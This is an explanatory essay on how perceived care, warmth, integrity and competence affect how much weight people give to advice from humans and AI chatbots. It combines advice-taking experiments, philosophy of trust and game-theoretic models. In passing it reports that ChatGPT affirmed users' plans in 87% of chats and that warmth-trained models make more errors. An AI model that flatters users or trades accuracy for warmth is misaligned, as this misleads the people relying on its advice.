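# How the belief that an adviser cares changes the weight people give to advice, from humans and from AI

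## How experiments measure the weight people give to advice

Research on advice-taking examines how people respond to advice when they already have an opinion. Psychologists have run laboratory experiments on it since the 1990s, at first mostly with human advisers and later also with algorithms and chatbots. Much of that work concerns whether people listen more to an adviser who knows more. But people also form a view of what the adviser wants, and that view may change how far they follow the advice.

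Suppose two people advise a patient with a bad knee to put off surgery for six months, and as far as she can tell, they know equally much about knees. She believes that one of them cares about her, meaning that he wants things to go well for her for her own sake, which is different from having a friendly manner. She believes the other is indifferent. If she gives more weight to the first person's recommendation, her belief about care must account for the difference, because the advice and the apparent expertise are the same. To test whether people behave this way, researchers need a numerical measure of how much weight a person gives to advice.

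### The judge-adviser experiment

The usual method is the judge-adviser experiment. The advice-taker, called the "judge", gives a first answer, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer.

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, ran a simple version of this kind of experiment. Thirty undergraduates used computers to answer 15 questions about dates from the last 300 years, such as the year the Suez Canal opened. The computer then showed them each question again, along with their own earlier answer (1905, say) and the answer of an adviser identified by a letter (adviser K: 1830), and they typed a final answer. The computer picked the advice at random from 50 real answers that other students had given in an earlier study. The students were not told the correct dates during the experiment. They earned a small bonus for each final answer that was more accurate than average, so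 they had a reason to use the advice well.

The weight of advice is the share of the distance from the first answer to the advice that the final answer covers:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If someone first answers 100, hears 140 from the adviser, and settles on 112, they have moved 12 of the 40 points toward the advice, so the weight is 12/40, or 0.3. The calculation works the same way when the advice is lower than the first answer. A student who moved from 1905 to 1890 after hearing 1830 moved 15 of the 75 years, a weight of 0.2. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, 1 means they adopted it, and 0.5 means they settled halfway between it and their first answer.

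Some answers do not fit the formula. If the advice is the same as the advice-taker's first answer, the denominator is zero and researchers drop the case. If the final answer overshoots the advice, they usually set the weight to 1, and if it moves away from the advice, they usually set it to 0. Few answers need this adjustment (in Yaniv's experiment, over 95% fell between the first answer and the advice), but it matters more in studies of an adviser's motives than in studies of competence. Someone who suspects an adviser of wanting to mislead may move away from the advice on purpose, and researchers will then record a weight of 0, the same as for someone who ignored the advice.

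### Egocentric discounting

Yaniv's students gave the advice a mean weight of 0.27, and 28 of the 30 averaged below 0.5. This seems too low, because the advisers were similar students and about as accurate, with a mean error of 50 years compared with the participants' 56. When two estimates are equally good and independent, their average tends to be more accurate than either one, because errors in opposite directions cancel. For example, the Suez Canal opened in 1869, so 1905 is 36 years too late and 1830 is 39 years too early, but their midpoint is off by less than two years. Using the correct dates, Yaniv estimated that the best average weight was 0.44.

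Studies repeatedly find that people favour their own first answer over equally good advice, a tendency called egocentric discounting. In *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, Wang and Du (2018) asked 50 people in China to estimate the number of coins in a glass and found that they gave the advice a mean weight of 0.24. The typical weight is about 0.3.

Yaniv's explanation is that people can recall the reasons for their own answer but not the reasons for the adviser's. The students who knew less, and so presumably had fewer reasons to recall, did give advice more weight (0.33, against 0.20 for the better informed). But this can't be the whole explanation. Wang and Du point out that people still discount advice on unfamiliar questions, where they have hardly any reasons of their own. And in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* (2011), participants often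 ignored advice when revising their own estimate but averaged when combining two other people's estimates, even though they had received identical feedback about accuracy.

Yaniv's students got most of the benefit of advice even though they discounted it. Advice cut their mean error from 56 years to 45. Adding 0.17 to the weight on every question would have raised the average weight to the best value, but it would have reduced the error by only another 3 to 6%, too little to distinguish from chance. So when adviser and advice-taker are about equally accurate, a modest rise in weight, whatever its cause, does not change accuracy much.

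### One average, several kinds of behaviour

The mean weight often doesn't describe how anyone in the experiment behaved. As Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024) show in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, someone who keeps their own answer 70% of the time and adopts the advice outright the other 30% has a mean weight of 0.3 without ever averaging. Yaniv's earlier data suggest a similar spread. Of the 450 single answers, 58% had a weight of about 0.3 or less, 22% had a weight of about 0.7 or more, and only a fifth fell in between. In a more systematic analysis, Soll and Larrick (2009) found that people mainly either choose between the two estimates or average them, so a chart of the weights has peaks at 0, 0.5 and 1.

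Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, turned this into a model with two stages. People first decide quickly whether to decline the advice, adopt it or compromise. Only those who compromise then make the more laborious decision of how far to move. The model can show at which stage an effect arises, whereas the mean weight combines both stages. Himmelstein and Budescu reanalysed an experiment in which people gave algorithms more weight than human advisers, and found that the difference came from the first stage. People were more likely to adopt an algorithm's advice in full, but those who compromised moved no further towards it than towards human advice.

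Love and colleagues found that simple averaging, rather than the mixture, best described most people in their study. They had 89 people judge the proportions of blue and orange in a display, with a recommendation from a machine and feedback after every trial. They analysed each person separately.

The mean weight alone doesn't show how individual people responded. Suppose an experiment finds that perceived care raises the mean from 0.3 to 0.4. Everyone may have moved a little further towards the caring adviser's opinion, or one person in ten may have adopted the advice completely instead of ignoring it. The second possibility is more worrying if the advice is bad.

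### What predicts the weight

Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 data sets with 17,296 participants. The mean weight was 0.39, higher than the usual 0.3, though their checks for missing studies suggest that the true figure is lower. The advice-taker's age, gender and culture made no detectable difference. When they entered the promising predictors together, only information about the adviser that bore on the likely quality of the advice still predicted the overall weight. People moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. The difference between low and neutral is uncertain. It was statistically significant in the combined analysis (p = 0.037), but Bailey and colleagues go on to treat the two groups as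 no different.

Single experiments can show a much larger gap between experts and novices. In Wang and Du's third study, people gave a weight of 0.51 to advice from someone trained in the coin task and 0.20 to advice from a novice. The expert's advice was also better and closer to people's first answers, but the gap remained after adjusting for that distance.

None of the dozen predictors that Bailey and colleagues list concerns what the adviser wants, so the meta-analysis does not show that competence matters and motives do not. They think that an adviser's trustworthiness, likability and similarity to the advice-taker probably influence the weight, but note that experiments of this type seldom measure them. Participants dealt with their adviser through a computer in 111 of the 129 samples, and met face to face in two. Wang and Du observe that experimenters usually tell participants that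 the adviser is an earlier participant, but nothing about the adviser's expertise or integrity.

The standard experiment is almost designed to exclude the adviser's motives. *Advice from artificial intelligence* (Baines, Dalal and colleagues, 2024) defines advice as communication with an "actual or apparent intent to guide" what the decision-maker does. The student who guessed 1830 for the Suez Canal had no such intent and didn't know that anyone would see the guess as advice. This keeps motives from affecting the measurement, but it also means that research with thousands of participants provides little evidence about the effect of believing that an adviser cares.

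A person who thinks an adviser means well may also expect better advice, because they expect the adviser to be more honest or to put in more effort. Perceived care would then increase the weight they give to the advice by raising its perceived quality. To find out whether perceived care has any further effect, an experimenter has to vary it while holding beliefs about quality constant.

With a neutral adviser, people moved 35% of the way toward the advice on questions with a definite answer, but 55% on subjective or uncertain ones, such as a forecast or a rating. This difference may matter here because decisions about surgery, jobs and relationships look more like the second kind.

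### When the choice is yes or no

The patient cannot move 30% of the way towards postponing an operation. For choices like hers, researchers count how often people change their answer to the adviser's. The most obvious measure is the share of final answers that match the advice, but this includes answers that matched from the start. Those cases show little about the advice's influence because people rarely change an answer that the adviser agrees with. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) reports that participants whose first answer already matched the AI's suggestion switched in only 6 of 375 cases.

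The better measure therefore leaves them out. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the formula:

switch fraction = decisions in which the person switched to the adviser's answer / decisions in which the two disagreed at first

Final agreement with advice can overstate how much people depend on it, because it includes decisions on which they already agreed. Suppose someone makes 100 decisions, agrees with the adviser from the outset on 80, and switches on 6 of the remaining 20. The final answers match the advice 86% of the time, but the switch fraction is 6 out of 20, or 0.3. In one condition of *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment with several AI advisers at once, final answers matched the advice 94% of the time and the switch fraction was 0.67.

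When nobody recorded people's first answers, researchers can compare those who saw the advice with a control group who did not, as in *Beyond AI advice* (2026). If 40% of the control group disagree with the AI on a case, and only 28% of those who saw its advice do, then the advice reduced disagreement by 12 of a possible 40 percentage points, which again gives 0.3. This figure describes the group, so it does not show which individuals changed their minds.

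A switch fraction of 0.3 doesn't mean that people gave the advice a weight of 0.3. If advice lowers someone's confidence in their answer from 90% to 55%, it has influenced them considerably, but they are still counted as not having switched.

### Trust, persuasion and reliance

Many experiments on caring advisers, and most on warm chatbots, ask people whether they trust the adviser instead of measuring how much weight they give to the advice. Stated trust is an attitude, which researchers measure with a questionnaire. Persuasion is a change in opinion, and reliance is acting on the advice. Weight of advice has elements of both persuasion and reliance, because the final estimate is a revised opinion and, when a bonus depends on it, also a small act.

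Trust and reliance tend to go together, but loosely. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking with AI help, people's trust in the system correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed it, which accounts for about 18% of the variation. In Wang and Du's study, trust in the advice and confidence in one's own answer together accounted for 51% of the variation in the weight people gave to advice. But Wang and Du asked only about trust in the advice's accuracy ("the advice is near to the true values") and deliberately left out trust based on an adviser's good intentions. Researchers can therefore use "trust" to mean quite different beliefs in different experiments.

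People's ratings of an adviser's reliability don't always match how often they follow its advice. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who received feedback rated an unhelpful assistant at 2.5 out of 7 for reliability but still followed its advice on 61% of the final trials.

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants to split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity after a live chat with ChatGPT or another person, or after no chat. Participants rated ChatGPT as far more trustworthy than the human advisers (by 0.92 standard deviations) and its advice as more convincing (by 0.91). But the average donation was £26 after talking to ChatGPT, £28 after talking to a person and £30 with no advice, and these differences were small enough to be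 due to chance.

Equal donations do not prove that people gave equal weight to advice from ChatGPT and from humans. When the advisers named a sum, ChatGPT and the humans suggested nearly the same amount, about £36. ChatGPT also affirmed what the person was doing in 87% of chats, against 47% for the humans, and advice that endorses a person's plan gives them no reason to change it. The experiment does show that stated trust can rise a lot without a change in behaviour.

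Persuasion differs from both in its purpose. Yaniv, who borrowed ideas from persuasion research, notes that a persuader wants to move the audience in a particular direction, while a person seeking advice wants to get the answer right. A message can change someone's opinion without changing what they do, because acting on it takes money or effort. A patient may also follow a doctor's instruction without being convinced by it.

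Advice can also affect people without shifting their answer or making them switch. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, found that when advice is close to people's first answer, they often keep that answer, which gives a weight of zero, but become more confident in it. Much of the influence of an adviser who seems to care might come from reassuring people about what they already meant to do.

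A preference for one adviser over another is weak evidence of how much people will rely on it unless we know what the adviser will do. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) asked 121 people to choose one of three AI advisers, or none, for a series of hypothetical tasks. People chose none 12% of the time when they would only consult the adviser, and 38% of the time when it would act on their behalf.

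## What it means for an adviser to care, to be indifferent, or to hold a value

The patient with the bad knee believes that one of her two advisers cares about her. Suppose he is a surgeon who also has a kind manner, a reputation for telling patients the truth, and twenty years' experience treating knees. These are separate facts about him, but she could easily mistake one for another.

Competence is how accurate or skilled an adviser is on the matter at hand. Warmth is a friendly, empathetic manner. Care, also called benevolence or goodwill, is concern for the person being advised for her own sake. A value commitment is a stable disposition to act on stated principles, such as honesty, even when doing so puts the adviser at a disadvantage. People blur these concepts in ordinary speech, and researchers often blur them in questionnaires, which makes it hard to tell which one an experiment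 has varied.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, reviewed the many qualities that earlier writers had thought necessary for trust and reduced them to three. Ability is skill within a particular domain, so a person may deserve trust on technical analysis but not on handling customers. Benevolence is the extent to which someone seems to want to do good to the truster, "aside from an egocentric profit motive". Integrity is adherence to principles that the truster finds acceptable. They note that Aristotle's *Rhetoric* has a similar list: intelligence, goodwill and character. In their model, all three qualities are the truster's perceptions, so "benevolence" corresponds to perceived care, whether or not the adviser actually cares.

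Mayer and colleagues' main example is an employee choosing a mentor. One candidate has great ability and spotless integrity but no attachment to the employee. If the employee confides a mistake, this mentor may use the information in whatever way helps the company most, even at the employee's expense. A benevolent mentor might try to protect the employee, but one who doesn't know how the organisation works could tell the wrong person and do damage. A third case is an able manager who treats other people badly but looks after one favourite. The favourite has good evidence of the manager's benevolence, but some reason to wonder how long it will last. Ability, benevolence and integrity can therefore each occur without the others, although Mayer and colleagues don't claim they are unrelated in practice.

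Integrity in their sense is narrower than value commitment, because the truster has to approve of the principles. Someone devoted to profit at all costs has a value commitment, but most people would not say that person has integrity. A surgeon might believe, on principle, that patients should not hear about rare complications. If his patient knew this, she would have reason to give his reassurance less weight.

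Mayer and colleagues also propose, without testing it, that integrity matters most early in a relationship and benevolence later. People can learn about a stranger's honesty from others, but they have to deal with him themselves to find out whether he cares about them. If that is right, a short experiment with an unseen adviser may understate the effect of care in a long relationship.

### What "warmth" covers

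Other psychologists work with two dimensions. Fiske, Cuddy and Glick (2007), in *Universal dimensions of social cognition*, argue that people everywhere judge each other on warmth and competence. Competence is close to ability, while warmth covers traits related to a person's perceived intentions, including friendliness, helpfulness, sincerity, trustworthiness and morality. They cite research by Bogdan Wojciszke in which two such dimensions accounted for 82% of the variation in how people saw everyday behaviour, though he called the warmth dimension "morality". Fiske and colleagues accept that "one could quibble" over combining trust and warmth, but they think the two go together consistently enough to justify combining them.

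This matters for research on advice because if the patient gives her surgeon a high score for warmth in this broad sense, she may mean that he smiled, that he told her the truth, or that he wants her to walk without pain.

Goodwin (2015), in *Moral Character in Person Perception*, argues that moral character is distinct from warmth. For example, Ludwig Wittgenstein was highly principled but notoriously severe with his students, while L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, had great charm but a doubtful character. Goodwin and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 9, how useful various traits were for judging someone's moral character and, separately, their warmth. Traits such as honesty, fairness and loyalty averaged 7.6 for morality and 5.5 for warmth, while being sociable, easygoing or funny averaged 5.2 for morality and 7.3 for warmth. When people judged individuals they knew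 or knew of, the purely moral traits explained almost eight times as much of the variation in their overall impressions as the purely warm ones.

People can admire someone overall without relying on his medical advice. Goodwin's division between morality and warmth also doesn't clearly place care, because the traits closest to it (kindness, empathy and helpfulness) scored high on both scales, at 7.3 for morality and 7.5 for warmth. Even these traits describe how a person treats people in general, whereas the patient wants to know her adviser's attitude to her.

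These schemes classify the same surgeon's traits differently. Mayer and colleagues would put his honesty under integrity and his concern for the patient under benevolence, but have no category for his bedside manner. Fiske and colleagues would put all three under warmth. Goodwin would move honesty to moral character and split concern between moral character and warmth. For advice, it is most useful to separate benevolence from integrity and to treat manner as a further category.

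The broad notion of warmth persists partly because people infer one good quality from another. Fiske and colleagues describe a modest "halo effect", in which people who rate someone as warmer tend to rate that person as more competent too. An experimenter who makes an adviser friendlier may therefore unintentionally make him seem more expert. Fiske and colleagues also report that people treat friendly behaviour as weak evidence of character, because anyone can be nice when it suits them, but give a single mean act much more weight. One unkind remark might therefore do more to convince the patient that her surgeon doesn't care than a pleasant manner would to convince her that he does.

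### Ways of not caring

An indifferent adviser does not care about the patient's good. A disinterested adviser has nothing to gain from her decision. This describes his situation, and he may have any attitude towards her. Her old friend, a retired nurse, is disinterested but cares about her a good deal.

A self-interested adviser recommends what benefits himself, as a surgeon paid for each operation might. Such an adviser can still care about the person he advises. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier describes a shopkeeper who wants profits but also wants his customers to come to no harm, at least when the two don't conflict. A hostile adviser wants things to go badly for the person he advises.

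These attitudes would distort the advice in different ways. An adviser who is both indifferent and disinterested has no reason to mislead her, but perhaps little reason to take trouble. A hostile adviser might say anything, whereas she can guess that the surgeon with a fee at stake is biased toward operating. If he tells her to wait, she has unusually good reason to believe him.

Some experiments on "benevolence" compare a helpful adviser with one who might mislead, and leave out the indifferent adviser. In *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, Jaquiery had people estimate the dates of events with help from two advisers, whose advice a computer generated in the same way. Participants read that one adviser "will give you the best advice that they can" and that the other "might sometimes try to direct you away from the correct answer". Even when participants rated a piece of advice as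 honest, they gave it a weight of 0.67 if it came from the helpful adviser and 0.48 if it came from the other. The comparison included only 15 people, but it replicated an earlier study with the same design.

Jaquiery's result shows that people are wary of a possible deceiver, but not that they respond to care, because an indifferent adviser could also give his best advice, out of habit or because it is his job. Jaquiery defines benevolence as the extent to which the interests of adviser and advice-taker overlap, but two strangers with shares in the same company can have overlapping interests without caring about each other. To test care against indifference, both advisers would have to be honest and equally accurate, and participants would have to believe that one wants them to do well and the other doesn't mind whether they do. Jaquiery's figures don't show whether the indifferent adviser's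 weight would be nearer to 0.67 or to 0.48.

### Hard cases

A competent but brusque surgeon tells a patient to wait six months, and so loses his fee. She can't tell from this recommendation whether he wants her to be well or refuses on principle to recommend an unnecessary operation to anybody. The difference would show up in situations his principles don't cover. Any honest surgeon would answer her questions truthfully, but one who cares about her would also mention a risk she didn't know to ask about, although a sufficiently demanding principle could lead him to do the same.

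Her kind but ignorant friend is caring and warm but not competent. Caring about her doesn't teach him anything about knees. It might make him more willing to admit that he doesn't know, which would be useful, but many people who love us confidently give bad advice.

A thermometer is accurate but has no motives. It strictly fits the definition of an indifferent adviser, though the word is odd for something that could never have cared. The patient loses nothing by its lack of concern, because it can't choose what to report. Her surgeon, however, decides which risks to mention, which alternatives to leave out and how hard to press. Baier puts this kind of discretion at the centre of trust. On her account, to trust someone is to let them look after something that matters to you and to leave part of the "how" to them. Care should therefore matter more the more discretion an adviser has. An AI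 chatbot differs from a thermometer in this respect, because its reply about a knee is a selection from many things it could have included, whether or not it has any motives for that selection.

A flatterer who is genuinely fond of the woman he advises warmly tells her that she has already made the right decision. Whether he cares about her depends on what he wants. If he agrees with her so that she will keep spending time with him, he is acting out of self-interest. If he sincerely thinks she needs to feel good now, he cares about her but is wrong about what is good for her. In both cases he lacks a commitment to honesty, even though he is fond of her.

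The adviser who wants a different life for her is a harder case. Suppose her father urges her to put off surgery because a mended knee would take her back to mountaineering, which he wishes she would give up. He cares about her, he may know a lot about knees, and he needn't say anything false. Baier writes that being loved gives us the best reason to think that our good is also a good for the other person, but that it usually doesn't ensure agreement on how to look after that good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust* describes a similar case, in which an employer cares about the women who work for him but believes sexist stereotypes about their intelligence, so he spares them difficult tasks that they would welcome. They can see that he means well, but they still don't trust him.

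An adviser can care about someone but share few of her aims. This difference in aims doesn't matter when she asks for the date of an event, because everyone agrees on what a good answer is. But it might matter as much as care does when she asks whether to have an operation.

### Goodwill, commitment and trust

Philosophers disagree about whether trust requires goodwill. Baier distinguishes trusting people from merely relying on them. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they would have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they were relying only on his routine. For Baier, trust is reliance on another person's goodwill, and it leaves us open to betrayal. She adds that trust is reasonable only if we have no good grounds to expect ill will or indifference. On this account, people can rely on an adviser they know is indifferent,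 but they can't reasonably trust that adviser.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* gives the main objections to Baier's view that trust is reliance on goodwill. Goodwill seems unnecessary, because we seem to trust strangers without assuming that they feel anything for us. It also seems insufficient, because a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting her. Baier's defenders can answer the first objection by widening "goodwill" to include conscientiousness or ordinary decency. Karen Jones, who once held a view like Baier's, came to think that this makes the word a "meaningless catchall" for any positive motive. Her worry also applies to research on advice. If goodwill includes conscientiousness, a surgeon who is strictly honest with everyone has goodwill towards the patient by definition, and no experiment could distinguish his care for the patient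 from his principles.

Katherine Hawley's *Trust, Distrust and Commitment* (2014) defines trust without reference to motives. On her account, you trust someone to do something if you believe they have a commitment to do it and you rely on them to meet it. You distrust them if you believe they have the commitment but don't rely on them to meet it. In one of her examples, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, a colleague regularly brings too much lunch to work because he is bad at judging quantities, and you eat what is left over. You rely on him, but you have no complaint if he brings less one day. You would have one if the two of you had planned to eat together and he had told you what he would bring. Hawley's commitments can be implicit, unwelcome or part of a role, like a doctor's. They are closer to obligations than to the value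 commitments defined above. A surgeon who has promised to be honest has a commitment in Hawley's sense even if he is a habitual liar.

Tallant (2017), in *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust*, objects to Hawley's definition of distrust because we often decline to rely on people we trust. Ethel is going on holiday, and her friend Alice promises to water her plants. Ethel gives the job to Alistair, who has been having a hard time and needs a reason to leave the house. By Hawley's definition, Ethel distrusts Alice, which is plainly false. Tallant proposes that declining to rely on someone counts as distrust only when the reason is doubt about whether one can rely on them. This seems right, and it matters for reading the experiments, because a person who gives advice a weight of 0 may have no doubts about the adviser and simply have better reasons of her own.

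If an AI system has no goodwill, then on Baier's account people can rely on its advice but can't properly trust it, and when it fails them they can be disappointed but not betrayed. Jones wrote in 1996 that we can rely on machinery but can trust only things with wills, which she took to include firms and government bodies. A user might then trust the company behind a chatbot while only relying on the chatbot. On Hawley's account, trust depends on whether anyone has made a commitment. The company can promise that its chatbot won't steer users towards sponsored products, although Hawley later doubted that the distinction between trust and reliance holds for groups. The chatbot can also produce the words "I will always be honest with you", but whether that is a commitment depends on whether a chatbot can have obligations.

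Neither account implies that the patient should give an AI's advice less weight. Both concern what trust is and when we may feel betrayed, and people can have good reason to rely heavily on something that could never betray them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Paul Faulkner's distinction between predictive and affective trust. Predictive trust is reliance plus a belief that the other party will do what we expect. Affective trust adds the belief that they ought to do it.

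### Whether an AI cares and whether people believe it does

Whether an AI system can care depends partly on what care requires. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) hold that language models lack the emotional architecture that supports empathy in humans. If care requires feeling, that lack would mean these models cannot care. If care is a stable disposition to act for a person's good, feeling may not be necessary, and the answer depends partly on how a system behaves when what would please the user differs from what would help them.

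Experiments on advice vary what people see or believe about an adviser, so they don't settle whether the adviser cares. Kadambi and colleagues instructed one model, Google's Gemini 2.0, to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence, and 58 people chatted with the resulting versions. On a seven-point scale, people rated their trust 2.3 points higher for the most competent versions than for the least competent, and 0.6 points higher for the warmest than for the least warm. Warmth above the medium level didn't increase trust further. The researchers changed only the model's instructions about how to respond, not whatever concern for users it had or lacked.

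This experiment only partly covers even the users' side of the question. "Warmth" meant friendliness, and participants rated nine qualities, including warmth, empathy and usefulness, but not whether the chatbot wanted things to go well for them. A user can find a chatbot charming and still assume it is indifferent. Other researchers have come closer to varying perceived care by telling people outright that an AI cares about them.

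Users have little direct evidence about whether an AI cares. They can get somewhat better evidence about whether it holds a value by asking a question whose unwelcome answer they already know, then pressing the AI for a different answer.

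## How much weight an adviser's care deserves

If the patient wants the most accurate answer, whether her surgeon cares about her matters only through its effect on his advice. Suppose she asks how many days after the operation she must wait before hiking. She guesses 100, and he says 110. We can use simple algebra to work out how far she should move her estimate toward his, and how much of that depends on what he wants.

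### A formula for the weight

Let J be the variance of the error in her guess, which is the average squared error. If J is 100, she is typically wrong by about 10 days. The surgeon's answer can be wrong for two reasons. He may misjudge how her knee will heal, and A is the variance of that error. He may also slant his answer because of something he wants, for instance by naming a short recovery so that she will agree to the operation. If she knows that he takes off 5 days on average, she can add them back. B is the variance of the slant that remains after this correction.

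Assume that these errors are independent. If she gives the corrected advice a weight of w, the average squared error of her final answer is

(1 − w)² × J + w² × (A + B)

A larger w makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The total is lowest when (1 − w) × J = w × (A + B), and solving for w gives

w = J / (J + A + B)

In *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, Bednarik and Schultze (2015) derive the same weight for an adviser with no slant. In their example, the advice-taker's variance is 3 and the adviser's is 1, so the advice deserves a weight of 0.75. Unpredictable slant adds to the adviser's variance.

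If J and A are both 100, the advice deserves a weight of 0.50 when B is 0 and 0.33 when B is 100. So if the patient suspected an unpredictable slant of about 10 days and then learned there was none, she should raise the weight by 0.17.

Care therefore deserves weight only if it lowers B or A. A surgeon's care lowers B if wanting his patient to do well makes him less inclined to slant his advice, and it lowers A if he spends longer over her scans. If A fell to 50 and B were 0, the right weight would be 0.67. But B is already near 0 for an adviser who is disinterested or strictly honest with everyone. Such an adviser's care justifies extra weight only if it makes them try harder, and only as far as their knowledge allows. A warm manner may accompany a larger A, as it does in AI models that make more errors after being trained to sound warm.

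Misjudging B usually adds little error. If B is really 100 and the patient gives the advice a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.33, her average squared error is 75 instead of 67, still below the 100 she would have without advice. A steady slant that she doesn't know about is much worse. If the surgeon always names a figure 20 days too short and she gives his advice a weight of 0.5, her average squared error is 150, so she would have done better to ignore him.

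The formula also suggests one reason people discount advice. With J and A equal to 100, the typical weight of 0.3 would be correct if B were about 133. Jaquiery (2021), in *Exploring Social Metacognition*, similarly argues that discounting is a rational response to the chance that advice is misleading, carelessly researched or misunderstood. In his evolutionary simulations, discounting emerged whenever any of these was possible. Yaniv's students had no reason to suspect their advisers, but they might have brought a habit of caution from ordinary life.

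Suspicion of slant probably explains only part of the discounting. In Watson and Morgan's *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?*, pairs of players answered the same questions one after the other. The second player saw either advice the first had chosen to give or the first player's actual answer, which the first player couldn't slant. According to Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, people moved 0.34 of the way towards the advice and 0.37 of the way towards the "spied" answer. The spied answers deserved a weight above 0.5 because the first player had easier versions of the problems, so people heavily discounted even answers that couldn't have been slanted.

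### When the advice may be insincere

B describes an adviser whose answer still depends on the truth. The patient might instead worry that his answer has no connection with the truth. Perhaps he makes up a figure for every patient to end the conversation.

Suppose insincere advice is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 200 days, so each day has a probability of 1/200, or 0.005. If the surgeon is sincere and has no slant, the distance d between his answer and hers has a variance of J + A = 200, which means they typically differ by about 14 days. If the errors follow a bell curve, the probability of sincere advice at distance d is about 0.0282 × exp(−d²/400) per day, which is 0.0220 at 10 days and 0.0005 at 40 days.

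Now suppose that, before hearing the advice, she thought he was 80% likely to be sincere. If he says 110 days, Bayes' rule gives a new probability of

(0.8 × 0.0220) / (0.8 × 0.0220 + 0.2 × 0.005) = 0.95

Sincere advice deserves a weight of 0.5 and insincere advice deserves 0, so she should give this advice a weight of 0.95 × 0.5, or about 0.47. If he says 140 days instead, the same calculation gives only a 29% chance that he is sincere, and the weight falls to 0.15.

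| Distance of advice from her guess | Weight if sincerity was 80% likely | Weight if sincerity was 99% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 20 days | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 30 days | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| 40 days | 0.15 | 0.46 |

When the advice is close to her own guess, her belief in his good intentions makes almost no difference. When he says 140 days, she should move her guess by 18 days if she was nearly sure of his sincerity and by 6 if she had some doubt. Belief in good intentions therefore matters most for surprising advice, and an experiment with human advisers in the next section supports this. But advice can be so surprising that she should mostly ignore it. If he says 160 days, she should give his answer a weight of only 0.03, even if she was 99% sure of his sincerity.

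The calculation would be the same if she feared that he was sincere but guessing, so evidence that people follow surprising advice from a caring adviser doesn't show whether they are responding to his motives or to his presumed competence. The calculation also assumes that an insincere adviser is careless. Someone who set out to deceive her would choose a plausible figure close to her own, so she couldn't judge his honesty by how close it was.

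### Advisers who anticipate the correction

Correcting for a known slant works only if the adviser doesn't expect the correction. If the surgeon knows that the patient will add 5 days to whatever he says, he can take off another 5. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that when lying carries no penalty and both sides understand each other's aims, an expert in this situation can credibly send only a vague message. Under certain assumptions, the message becomes more informative as the two sides' preferences become more similar.

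Suppose the best time for the patient's operation is somewhere between 0 and 12 months away. The surgeon knows when it is, but to the patient every time in that range is equally likely. He would like her to have the operation one month earlier than is best for her. Each of them wants the date to be as close as possible to their own ideal.

She can't trust an exact figure from him, because he would always make it one month too short. But she can believe a rougher statement. Suppose he says "soon" when the best wait is under 8 months and "later" when it is longer. If she hears "soon", she waits 4 months, the middle of that range, and if she hears "later", she waits 10. When the best wait is exactly 8 months, he would like her to wait 7, which is equally far from 4 and 10. When the best wait is shorter than that, he prefers 4, and when it is longer, he prefers 10, so he has no reason to mislead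 her about which range it is in.

If he wanted the operation only half a month early, he could credibly distinguish three ranges: 0 to 6 months, 6 to 10, and 10 to 12. Her typical error would be 1.4 months, compared with 2 months if he wanted it a month early and 3.5 months with no advice. If he wanted it three months early or more, nothing he said could help her. *Proximate preferences and almost full revelation in the Crawford–Sobel game* (2014) proves that the expert reveals almost everything when the two sides' preferences are close enough.

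This gives the patient another reason to value an adviser who cares about her, because he is likely to want something close to what she wants. But care doesn't guarantee similar aims. The father who wants to keep his daughter off mountains would have as much reason as a self-interested surgeon to distort the date. The model also leaves out advisers who won't lie. A surgeon firmly committed to honesty would tell her the exact number of months even if he wished it were smaller.

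### A closer adviser or a better-informed one

The patient may have to choose between a friend who shares her aims and a surgeon who knows more. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) analyses this choice for a political leader. The leader has to pick a number between 0 and 1 without knowing which number is right. She has one yes-or-no clue, which is more likely to be "yes" the higher the right number is. One adviser has a separate clue that is as reliable as hers. The other has a less reliable clue but has aims closer to hers.

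A biased adviser may still tell the truth, because a lie could move the leader's decision too far. When the leader relies on her own clue and one equally good clue from an adviser, changing his report moves her decision by 0.25. Suppose he would like her decision to be 0.1 higher than is best for her. If he tells the truth, he expects her decision to be 0.1 too low for him. If he lies to push it up, he expects it to be 0.15 too high, so he does better by being honest. He has no reason to lie as long as his bias is at most 0.125, half the change a lie would make.

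If she also consults a second adviser with an equally good clue, each report moves her decision by only 0.2. A lie is then less likely to overshoot, so the limit falls to 1/10. Adding a loyal adviser can therefore lead a better-informed adviser to stop telling the truth.

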